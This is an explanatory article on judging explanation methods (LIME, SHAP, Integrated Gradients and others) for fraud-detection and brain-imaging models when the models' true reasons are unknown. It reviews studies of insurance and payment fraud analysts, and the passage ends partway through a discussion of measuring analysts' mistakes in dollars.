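# Judging explanations of fraud-detection and brain-imaging models when the true reasons are unknown

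## What explanation methods compute and why the result is hard to check

An explanation method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and reports which parts of the input mattered for the model's output. It usually gives each feature of the input a number, called an attribution. When the input is an image, software draws the attributions over it in colour to make a heatmap. Most of the methods common in fraud detection and neuroimaging date from 2013 to 2017, and their inventors tried them mainly on photographs and text.

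A bank's fraud model receives each card payment as a row in a table, with columns for the amount, the hour, the shop's country, the number of payments in the past day, whether the phone is new to the account, and perhaps a few hundred more. The model, often an ensemble of decision trees, returns a score between 0 and 1. The bank approves payments with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends those in between (the review band) to a human analyst. The analyst wants to know which facts about the payment raised its score, because she should check those.

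A convolutional neural network, which slides small filters over an image, can take a three-dimensional MRI scan of a head and return the probability that the patient has Alzheimer's disease. The scan may contain a million or more voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. A neurologist wants to know where in a particular patient's brain the network detected signs of disease. A researcher may also hope to learn from the network where the disease appears in patients' brains generally.

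The bank's records show whether a payment turned out to be fraudulent, and the hospital's records contain a diagnosis, but no record shows which columns or voxels the model used. Engineers can print every weight of the network, but nobody can work out the model's reasons by reading a few million of them. There is therefore no ground truth, meaning a list of the right features, to check an explanation against.

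### How the methods arrive at their numbers

LIME needs only the model's outputs. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) generate several thousand altered copies of the input by switching off some of its parts, and collect the model's output for each copy. They weight the copies by their closeness to the original and fit a simple linear model with a limited number of features, whose coefficients are the attributions. For images, the parts are superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME greys out. They acknowledge that no linear model will be faithful if the original model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, and that no single patch explains why a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro". They considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and identifies several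 sources of uncertainty in the fit.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among the players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. The calculation starts at a base value, which is the expected score when nothing is known about the payment. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected score. Because a feature's credit can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

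Suppose A is "the phone is new to the account" and B is "the payment came at night". The expected score is 0.10 with neither known, 0.30 with only A known, 0.20 with only B known, and 0.60 with both known.

| Order of revealing | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.20, which add up to the whole rise of 0.50. A alone accounts for 0.20 and B alone for 0.10. The remaining 0.20 appears only when the two occur together, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. The analyst sees two bars and can't tell from them that 0.20 of the rise depends on the combination.

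Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties: they sum to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature whose effect on the model grows never loses credit. In practice, the expected score is hard to estimate. SHAP software often assumes that the features are independent, so it may pair the amount of this payment with another customer's spending history, in combinations that no real account would produce. Exact calculation also requires going through every subset of the features, which means over a billion subsets for thirty features. Tree SHAP is a fast, exact method for tree models. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) reports using it to explain a model of 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

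TreeInterpreter, an open-source package for decision trees and random forests, needs less computation than SHAP. It follows the input down the tree from the root. At each split, it credits the change in the average prediction to the feature used for that split. In a forest, it averages these credits over the trees. *Learning from the machine* (2017) describes this calculation for a forest that classifies galaxies. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction at the root, but within each tree they reflect only one order of revealing the features, the order in which the tree splits on them. In the payment example, a tree that split on A first would give A 0.20 and B 0.30, the reverse of SHAP's ranking.

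Lundberg and colleagues built a small example in which TreeInterpreter's method gives a symptom less credit even though it matters more to the model. A tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. A quarter of the patients fall in each leaf, so the average prediction is 20. The tree splits on fever first, and for a patient with both symptoms the method gives fever 20 and cough 40. A second tree adds 10 to the prediction whenever the patient coughs, and it splits on cough first. Cough's credit falls to 25, while fever's rises to 40. SHAP gives each symptom 30 in the first tree, and gives cough 35 and fever 30 in the second. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) found the same bias in trees that require many conditions at once. Splits near the root got much less credit than splits near the leaves, though every condition was equally necessary.

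The remaining methods work on neural networks, and most of them begin with the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. (Trees have no useful gradient, because a slightly larger amount usually ends in the same leaf.) *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel, which takes one backward pass through the network, and displayed its absolute size. This map shows where a tiny change would alter the score most, but not what produced the score. If a fraud network's score rises with the number of payments in the last hour and levels off at five, the gradient for that feature is zero at twenty payments. Plain gradients would then give the feature no importance, even though it raised the score.

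Input × Gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to show how this differs from using the gradient alone. An investor has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, and future capital is 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying them by the amounts gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the future capital comes from the first. The multiplication also means that an input value of zero always gets an attribution of zero. If black is coded as 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

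In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) reduce the speckle in gradient maps by adding random noise to the image, computing the gradient map, repeating this up to about 50 times and averaging the maps. They preferred the maps made with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's range of values. They argue that a large network's gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person, so a local average is more meaningful than the value at one point. They concede that nobody can determine in advance whether the speckle is an artefact or a true picture of how the network decides. Without a ground truth, they judged the maps by whether the highlights fell on the object.

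Integrated Gradients was designed to credit features whose effect on the output has levelled off, which plain gradients miss. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines the method using a baseline input that represents the absence of information, such as a black image for photographs. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between its actual and baseline values. The attributions sum exactly to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. In practice this takes between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network. Choosing a baseline is harder outside photography, because an all-black brain scan represents a head without a brain and a row of zeros in a payment table represents a payment of zero at midnight,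 rather than an absence of information.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron with relevance 0.8 received 3 units from one neighbour and 1 from another, they get 0.6 and 0.2. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined the method by constraints like this one and pointed out that many different rules satisfy them, some of which give meaningless maps. "LRP" therefore refers to a family of rules, and two studies that both use it may have used different ones. Ancona and colleagues proved that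 one common version equals Input × Gradient in any network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, a widely used function that passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero.

Grad-CAM loses fine detail because it builds its picture from small maps. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradients of the class score at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of these maps, each responding to some pattern. The method weights each map by its average gradient, adds up the weighted maps, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the input. If the last layer has six cells along a brain 17 centimetres long, each cell covers nearly three centimetres, which is wider than the hippocampus, whose shrinkage is among the best-known signs of Alzheimer's.

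### Why they disagree

The methods that Ancona and colleagues compared (Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and two others) all give the same answer on a linear model with a baseline of zero. On other models their answers differ, and a better algorithm will not fix this, because one number per feature cannot capture the effects of features in combination. Ancona and colleagues wanted the attributions for any group of features to add up to the change in output when that group is removed. They proved that none of the methods can satisfy this for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

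Theorems have not settled which method is right either. For a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at (1, 3) against a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, which limits the result. The Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, called the choice between the two "somewhat subjective", even though theorems have been offered for each method to show that it alone satisfies a set of reasonable requirements. The original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients do not hold as first stated. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples published since then and proves new versions from other sets of axioms. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly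 Attribute Features?* that the field has no agreed definition of attribution. If SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree over a brain scan, one of them may have failed, or the two may only be using different definitions of attribution.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

People who call an explanation good may mean that it accurately reflects what the model computes (faithfulness), that it agrees with what people or the scientific literature expect (plausibility), or that it improves the decisions of the person who sees it (utility). Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration use the same three criteria for medical imaging in *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), where they score fidelity, plausibility and usefulness separately. They also score how consistent an explanation stays under small changes to the image.

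An invented payment shows how much the three can differ. A cardholder spends €840 at an online electronics shop at 3:10 a.m., from a phone new to the account. The payment is genuine; she works nights and has just replaced her phone. The model gives the payment a fraud score of 0.62, and an analyst who saw no explanation would decline it. The model's workings are also invented. Nearly all of the score comes from a code for the version of the shop's checkout software, which happened to coincide with a wave of fraud in the training data.

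Suppose the explanation lists only the software code. It is faithful, but it is neither plausible nor useful, because the analyst can't make sense of it and declines the payment as she would have done without it.

Suppose instead that the explanation lists the hour, the new phone and the high amount. Any fraud investigator would find that list plausible, but the model hardly used those features. The explanation makes the analyst more confident in declining a genuine payment.

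Or suppose the explanation lists the delivery address, which the model ignored. The analyst finds this reason absurd because the parcel is going to the cardholder's own home. She opens the address record to check it, finds eleven earlier deliveries that nobody disputed, and approves the payment. The explanation was useful although it was false and seemed absurd to her. One lucky case proves little, because utility is an average over many decisions. It can also be negative. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reading medical images did worse when the researchers gave them deliberately wrong computer marks.

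### An odd explanation or an odd model

The software code in that example illustrates a problem that recurs throughout this subject. When an explanation highlights something odd, either the method is wrong or the model really does use the odd feature, and the explanation alone can't show which. Zhou and colleagues imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre, where the cancer centre's images have a small timestamp in the corner. A heatmap that highlights the corner could be a valuable discovery that the model relies on the timestamp, or the heatmap could be faulty. A third possibility is that the model uses the highlighted feature only to cancel noise in another one, in which case the feature is called a suppressor variable.

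A sensible-looking explanation is no safer. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes four cases for a classifier that labels a picture "bird". A map that looks right may come from a sound model and a faithful method, or from a flawed model and an unfaithful method that happens to hide the flaw. A map that looks wrong may come from a flawed model and a faithful method, or from a sound model and an unfaithful method. Someone who judges by appearance will therefore trust the flawed model in the second case and distrust the sound model in the fourth.

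Sundararajan and colleagues tried to test their own method, but every experiment they could think of mixed up the model's errors, the method's errors and artefacts from altering the data, so they turned to axioms.

Evidence from outside an explanation can help show whether it is right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. According to LIME, it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". The researchers then found that "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and that 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. This does not prove that the classifier used the word, but it does show that the classifier could have learned a shortcut, and together with LIME's output it is strong evidence that it did. The researchers could make this check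 because they saw at once that the words were irrelevant to the topic and knew what to count.

Zhou and colleagues (2021) removed the ambiguity by creating data for which the correct explanation was known. They took photographs of similar-looking bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered the images of one class, for instance with a watermark or a blur. A classifier could do well only by using the alteration. They trained 100 such models, of which 70 per cent passed 95 per cent accuracy, and measured how much of the attribution from five methods fell on the altered region. Nearly all of it should have, but none of the methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution inside regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with the 40 per cent expected from a random map. Models trained on unaltered data still lack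 a known correct explanation, and Dembinsky and colleagues (January 2026) list this missing ground truth among the main obstacles.

### Judging by eye

The most common way to judge an explanation is still to look at it, which has some value with photographs. Anyone can see where a bird is in a photograph, so a heatmap that covers the bird has at least passed a test it could have failed. But Ancona and colleagues warn that people prefer explanations close to their own expectations over methods that may reflect the network better. Checking only whether the heatmap covers the object can also mislead, because a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on.

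A row of payment data gives a reader much less to check an explanation against than an image does. It has no shapes or neighbouring pixels, and many of its columns are ratios and running totals that mean something only to the engineers who built them. Several columns will contain nearly the same information, such as the amount and the amount relative to the customer's average, so a method can shift credit from one to the other without anybody noticing. Almost any feature can also be made to sound suspicious. An analyst who sees "night-time" or "day-time" beside a high score can think of a reason why either would suggest fraud.

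Explanations of brain-scan models are hard to check by eye, even though the scans look readable. The signs of Alzheimer's disease are differences of degree in the thickness and volume of tissue, spread over many regions, and they overlap with the effects of ordinary ageing. Nobody can outline the exact set of voxels that a perfect classifier should use in one patient's scan. The literature on the disease is also so large that a researcher can find a paper to support a highlight in many regions. A heatmap over the hippocampus will look convincing whether or not the network used that region.

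### Three kinds of evaluation

If looking at an explanation is not enough to judge it, one has to measure something. The usual classification of evaluations comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), which divides them by who takes part and in what task.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher defines a formal proxy for quality and computes it automatically, for example with a removal test, which deletes the top-ranked features and records the change in output. Such evaluation is inexpensive and repeatable, and it suits methods still in development. A review by Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with such measures and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They do not all test the same property. The review's online companion, maintained by the German research centre DFKI, distinguishes two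 tests that look alike because both compare an explanation with a known answer. The comparison tests faithfulness if the answer follows from how the researchers constructed the data, and plausibility if human annotators supplied the answer.

In human-grounded evaluation, people, often laypeople, do a simplified task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists the standard designs, in which participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. The first design rewards plausibility. Predicting the output comes closer to testing whether the explanation conveys anything about the model, but participants can also succeed by knowing the right answer to the model's task.

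Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who do it. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors who make diagnoses with the system's help and whose performance is compared with a reasonable baseline. A bank could similarly have fraud analysts decide on real payments with and without explanations. This kind of evaluation costs the most, because experts' time is expensive and a small gain takes many decisions to detect, but it is the only one of the three that measures utility directly. The model's reasons remain unknown, so explanations that improve the analysts' decisions may still be wrong about the model, as with the delivery address in the invented payment.

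## Insurance fraud experts who accepted conflicting explanations

*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) describes a trial in which the Dutch insurer Achmea tested explanations for sick-leave insurance on its own fraud experts, the people who would use them. Achmea estimated that as many as 5 per cent of its policies were fraudulent and knew that it caught only a fraction of them. Its training data held about 40,000 sick-leave policies with 49 features each, and only 129 policies were labelled as fraud. If the 5 per cent estimate held for these policies, about 2,000 were fraudulent, and the model learned from data in which most of them counted as honest.

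The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each, with 1.3 million decisions in all. Its error rate, estimated on records left out when each tree was grown, was 27.7 per cent. Until then the experts had received only a score for each policy and had to investigate by hand whether the suspicion was justified.

Collaris and colleagues built two dashboards. The first ranked a policy's features by their contribution to the score, using the same kind of calculation as TreeInterpreter, which credits each feature with the changes in the score at its splits. It also showed a partial dependence plot beside each feature, a curve of how the score changes when that feature varies and the rest of the policy stays the same. The second dashboard showed rules. To produce them, the software collected the policy's path through every tree, dropped conditions that made little difference to predictions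 for similar artificial policies, and ranked the remaining rules. The dashboard also showed how closely these rules matched the forest.

The five fraud experts who saw the results were very positive. They preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise, and cared less for the partial dependence plots, most of which were almost flat. The researchers write that the dashboards dramatically sped up the filtering of cases, but they report no timings or count of correct decisions, and their evidence for usefulness is the experts' opinions.

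### What the experts did not question

The three techniques picked out different features. The features with the highest contributions differed from those whose partial dependence curves varied most, and the most important rules used a third set. One reason is that the forest relied on combinations of features. Suppose a forest gives a high score to any policy with at least three of five warning signs, and a policy has all five. Changing one sign leaves four, so the score stays the same and every partial dependence curve for that policy is flat. In a tree that checks only signs 1, 2 and 3, only those signs contribute to the score, while a rule from another tree may use signs 3, 4 and 5.

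The fraud team and the insurer's data scientists didn't mind that the explanations conflicted. They readily trusted them and did not question them, even when provoked. Collaris and colleagues called this alarming because researchers often evaluate explanations by testing them on users. If experts approve of any explanation they are shown, their approval can't be used to tell good explanations from bad ones.

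The experts also read the explanations as causes. A high contribution for the length of a sickness means that the forest found a correlation in past labels and raises its score for such policies. It is not evidence that long sickness leads to fraud, and it does not show what the score would have been if the sickness had been shorter. In the example with five warning signs, changing a feature with a large contribution does not change the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, reports both misreadings in published applied work.

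Some of the explanations were absurd because missing values in the data had been filled in with numbers such as 9999, which pushed the forest's thresholds to unrealistic values. For example, a rule could predict fraud when a sickness had lasted less than 50 years. That condition only separates policies with a recorded duration from policies with a filled-in one.

### Why methods disagree about one prediction

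LIME and SHAP both compare the model's output for the actual input with its outputs for altered copies, so their explanations depend on how they make and weight the copies.

Feature-attribution methods use reference data to stand in for a feature they treat as unknown. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to the fraud score for each week of sickness, and a policy records 10 weeks. Against a reference of zero weeks, the feature contributes +0.20. Against an average of 15 weeks, it contributes −0.10. Both calculations are correct, but the same 10 weeks look suspicious in one chart and reassuring in the other. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' contributions.

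The methods also differ in which copies count as close to the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight common methods all fit a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input. LIME gives the most weight to copies that differ little from the original, while KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, weights copies so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values. In the earlier payment example, those values were 0.30 for the new phone and 0.20 for the hour. As LIME's neighbourhood narrows, its coefficients approach 0.40 and 0.30, because it then compares the payment only with copies that lack one of the two facts. Han and colleagues proved that if the original model is not itself linear, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in some other, so asking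 which explanation is best makes sense only after choosing a neighbourhood.

Another choice is how much of a combined effect to credit to each feature. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model whose output is 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, where every feature averages zero. For an input of X1 = 2, X2 = 1, X3 = 1 and X4 = 2, the output is 11. The table gives each feature's credit when the method fills in unknown features independently of the known ones.

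| Feature | Revealed alone | Shapley value | Removed from the full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| X2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| X3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

X1 gets nothing in the first column and ties for first place in the last.

Methods can also disagree when features are correlated. In the same example, X4 tends to follow X3. Some methods fill in unknown features with values that are likely given the known ones. When X3 is known to be 1, such a method fills in higher values for X4, so it gives X3 alone a credit of 3 instead of 1. Statisticians call this the conditional approach. The table uses the marginal or interventional approach, which fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two Shapley values can differ by any factor when features are perfectly correlated, so "the Shapley value" is undefined unless the approach is also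 reported.

How the table is prepared can also affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites work in which grouping ages into bands changed the importances SHAP assigned, although the trained classifier stayed the same.

### Measuring the disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies what they would call a disagreement. Of these, 24 said that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the fraction of their top *k* features that two explanations share.

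Explanations A and B are invented examples for the same policy. A lists sickness duration (+0.30), age (−0.20), wage (+0.10) and region (+0.05). B lists sickness duration (+0.25), wage (+0.15), age (+0.12) and region (−0.02). The first four measures below use the top three features, and the last two use all four.

| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top features in both lists | 3/3 |
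| Rank agreement | Shared top features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top features with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |

These explanations agree perfectly by the first measure, even though the person's age is a sign of honesty in one and a sign of fraud in the other.

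Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants, and German Credit, which has twenty describing loan applicants. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that one method tended to rank features high that the other ranked low. Feature agreement for the top five features looked better, but it could not fall below 0.6, because any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Since Achmea's data had 49 features and its model was far more complex, its conflicting explanations were probably not unusual.

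Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Input × Gradient consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. They differ largely by definition, because only the second pair multiplies by the input values.

Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often met such disagreements at work. One described two explanations of a loan denial, in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in the first and against it in the second. This participant said the prediction "can be trusted with the former explanation, but not with the latter." Both explanations were of the same prediction by the same model, so the participant's trust depended only on which explanation method was used.

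In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and Input × Gradient in 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another 32 per cent were that one explanation matched intuition better. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and 36 per cent had no way to resolve them.

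### How a familiar list becomes a convincing story

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether people notice when an explanation makes no sense. They showed 197 people with machine-learning experience a model that predicts income from census data, with explanations either from SHAP or from a generalised additive model, a type of model that lets users plot each feature's effect. For about half the participants, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. One wrote that a college degree, full-time private-sector work, marriage and white race together indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

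Each of those features has some connection with income, which is why the story was easy to come up with. As with night-time and day-time payments, if a reader can justify either version, finding one of them sensible is no evidence about the model.

People tend to stop checking once they have an explanation that fits. Kaur and colleagues also ran a smaller study, in which 11 data scientists explored the income model in person. The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at 38. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average incomes in the data, found the same pattern and concluded that nothing was wrong, although the comparison used the same corrupted ages. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems presented to them, yet rated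 their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Psychologists call this gap the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts the original experiments, in which people felt they understood bicycles and zippers until they had to explain them in detail. It also describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt explanations had helped them understand a model, but they predicted its decisions poorly.

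Newer explanations read more smoothly, which may widen the gap. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had a language model write text to accompany charts from SHAP, LIME and other methods. Among 128 participants, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 on five-point scales, and nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in perceived understanding. The researchers did not test whether participants understood the models any better, so it is unclear whether the higher trust was deserved. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of a predictive-policing system in two user studies. One format raised trust in the first study, but no format made participants better at trusting the system only when they should. Participants in the first study used the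 system to confirm their professional intuition.

Confirmation bias may not be the only cause. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants rated explanations that conflicted with each other as useful, even though these did not improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that such explanations reinforced prior beliefs, but found no strong evidence that they had a special effect. Participants mostly kept to their first decision whichever explanation they saw. Achmea's experts may have trusted the dashboards because they looked professional, or because their work did not require them to choose between the explanations.

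### When expert review helps and when disagreement is harmless

Expert review does catch some errors. Four of the 11 data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues noticed the jump at age 38. In the survey, a participant with only two months of machine-learning experience spotted it and worried that the model was describing one group of people. Those who used the charts to look for problems tended to argue against deploying the model. Participants were also less confident in the model itself when the feature names were scrambled.

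This defence works when an error contradicts what the reviewer knows and the reviewer then checks the data. Nobody can be sick for 50 years, so a fraud expert who reads that condition has reason to ask where the number came from. Review offers little protection against errors that look normal. Kaur and colleagues had also split federal employees into three differently named categories, and only one of the 11 participants noticed.

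Conflicting explanations can also all be right. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares a rejected loan applicant with a biologist. The applicant wants to know what would change the model's decision, and marginal Shapley values were more useful for this than conditional ones. The biologist wants to find genes related to a disease, and conditional values recovered more of the true features when the model had kept only a few of several correlated ones. At Achmea, an expert could reasonably use contributions to see what had raised a score and partial dependence to see whether correcting one entry would lower it. But accepting both is reasonable only if the expert knows what each one measures, and Achmea's experts mistook contributions for causes.

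Sarpong and Commey propose several checks before calling two explanation methods contradictory. The analyst confirms that both methods explain the same output using the same features, compares their reference data and how they treat unknown features, and reruns each with more samples to measure its random error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a substantive disagreement.

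Agreement between explanation methods is also weak evidence, because developers can train for it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree on them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single explanation of one prediction tells the reader nothing tangible about a model unless the developer can also vouch that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for similar inputs. Achmea's experts had no such assurance about a model with 50,000 trees.

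## Payment fraud analysts who decided with and without explanations

The fraud experts at Achmea liked their explanations, but the explanations may not have improved their decisions. A team at Feedzai, a Portuguese company that sells fraud-detection software, tested whether explanations improve decisions, using past payments to a large online retailer for which the outcomes were known. The team later repeated the experiment with colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University. The same three professional analysts took part both times. The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether the model's score improved the analysts' accuracy, and neither produced reliable evidence that explanations did.

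### An experiment in which half the payments were fraudulent

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) used the retailer's own fraud model, a variant of the random forest. They took payments only from the review band, where scores were middling, and selected them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts could approve or decline each payment.

In the first stage, the analysts saw only the payment's details and history. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. All three methods used the same display, so the analysts could not prefer one for its graphics. The display listed the six features with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

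| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per payment | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
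| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

Analysts who saw the score without explanations were hardly more accurate than a coin toss, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. Explanations appear to recover much of the lost accuracy, and Jesus and colleagues wrote in their summary that all three explanation methods improved accuracy over the score alone.

The statistics don't support so firm a statement. The drop from 62.0 to 51.0 per cent had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 8 per cent of the time if the condition had no effect. That is significant under the study's threshold of 0.10, but not under the 0.05 that most research uses. The gains from explanations, between 5.5 and 8.7 points, met neither threshold. Jesus and colleagues had chosen 300 payments per method to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point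 difference, so the experiment was too small to tell whether explanations improved accuracy.

The evidence on speed was stronger. The score cut the average decision time by a quarter (p < 0.01), and the analysts were also faster with each explanation than with the payment data alone. No explanation changed the time significantly compared with the score alone.

The researchers measured agreement on the roughly one-eighth of payments that all three analysts decided. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With the score, kappa was near zero because pairs of analysts agreed 63 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. They approved about 77 per cent of the payments, and two people who each approve 77 per cent at random will agree 65 per cent of the time (0.77² + 0.23²). With LIME, kappa was 0.53, but that figure rests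 on fewer than 40 payments, and agreement does not show that the analysts' decisions were correct.

The analysts also rated each explanation. LIME scored lowest on helping them decide faster, possibly because its explanations were repetitive. It used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 89.7 per cent of its explanations. TreeInterpreter used 107 features, and its most frequent one appeared in 45.3 per cent. As at Achmea, the methods often gave different explanations for the same case. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter had only 23.5 per cent of their six features in common.

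### A repeat closer to the analysts' job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, thought the first experiment differed from the analysts' real work in ways that could change the result. The retailer's model scores payments from 0 to 1,000, and analysts review those scoring from 500 to 617, of which 15 per cent are fraudulent. Analysts who expect this rate will probably approve too many payments in a sample that is 50 per cent fraudulent, as they seem to have done in the first experiment.

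The repeat study therefore kept the true rate of 15 per cent. It used 500 payments in every condition and let the analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. It also measured their mistakes in money and added two conditions with fake explanations.

Like the first experiment, this one included a condition in which analysts saw the score without an explanation. Some studies leave that condition out. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss a 2018 trial in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, so the whole improvement could have come from the predictions.

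### Counting mistakes in dollars

Accuracy is a poor measure when fraud is rare. Someone who approved every payment in the repeat would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Accuracy also gives the same weight to a 5-dollar mistake as to a 5,000-dollar one, and to losing a customer as to losing a television to theft.

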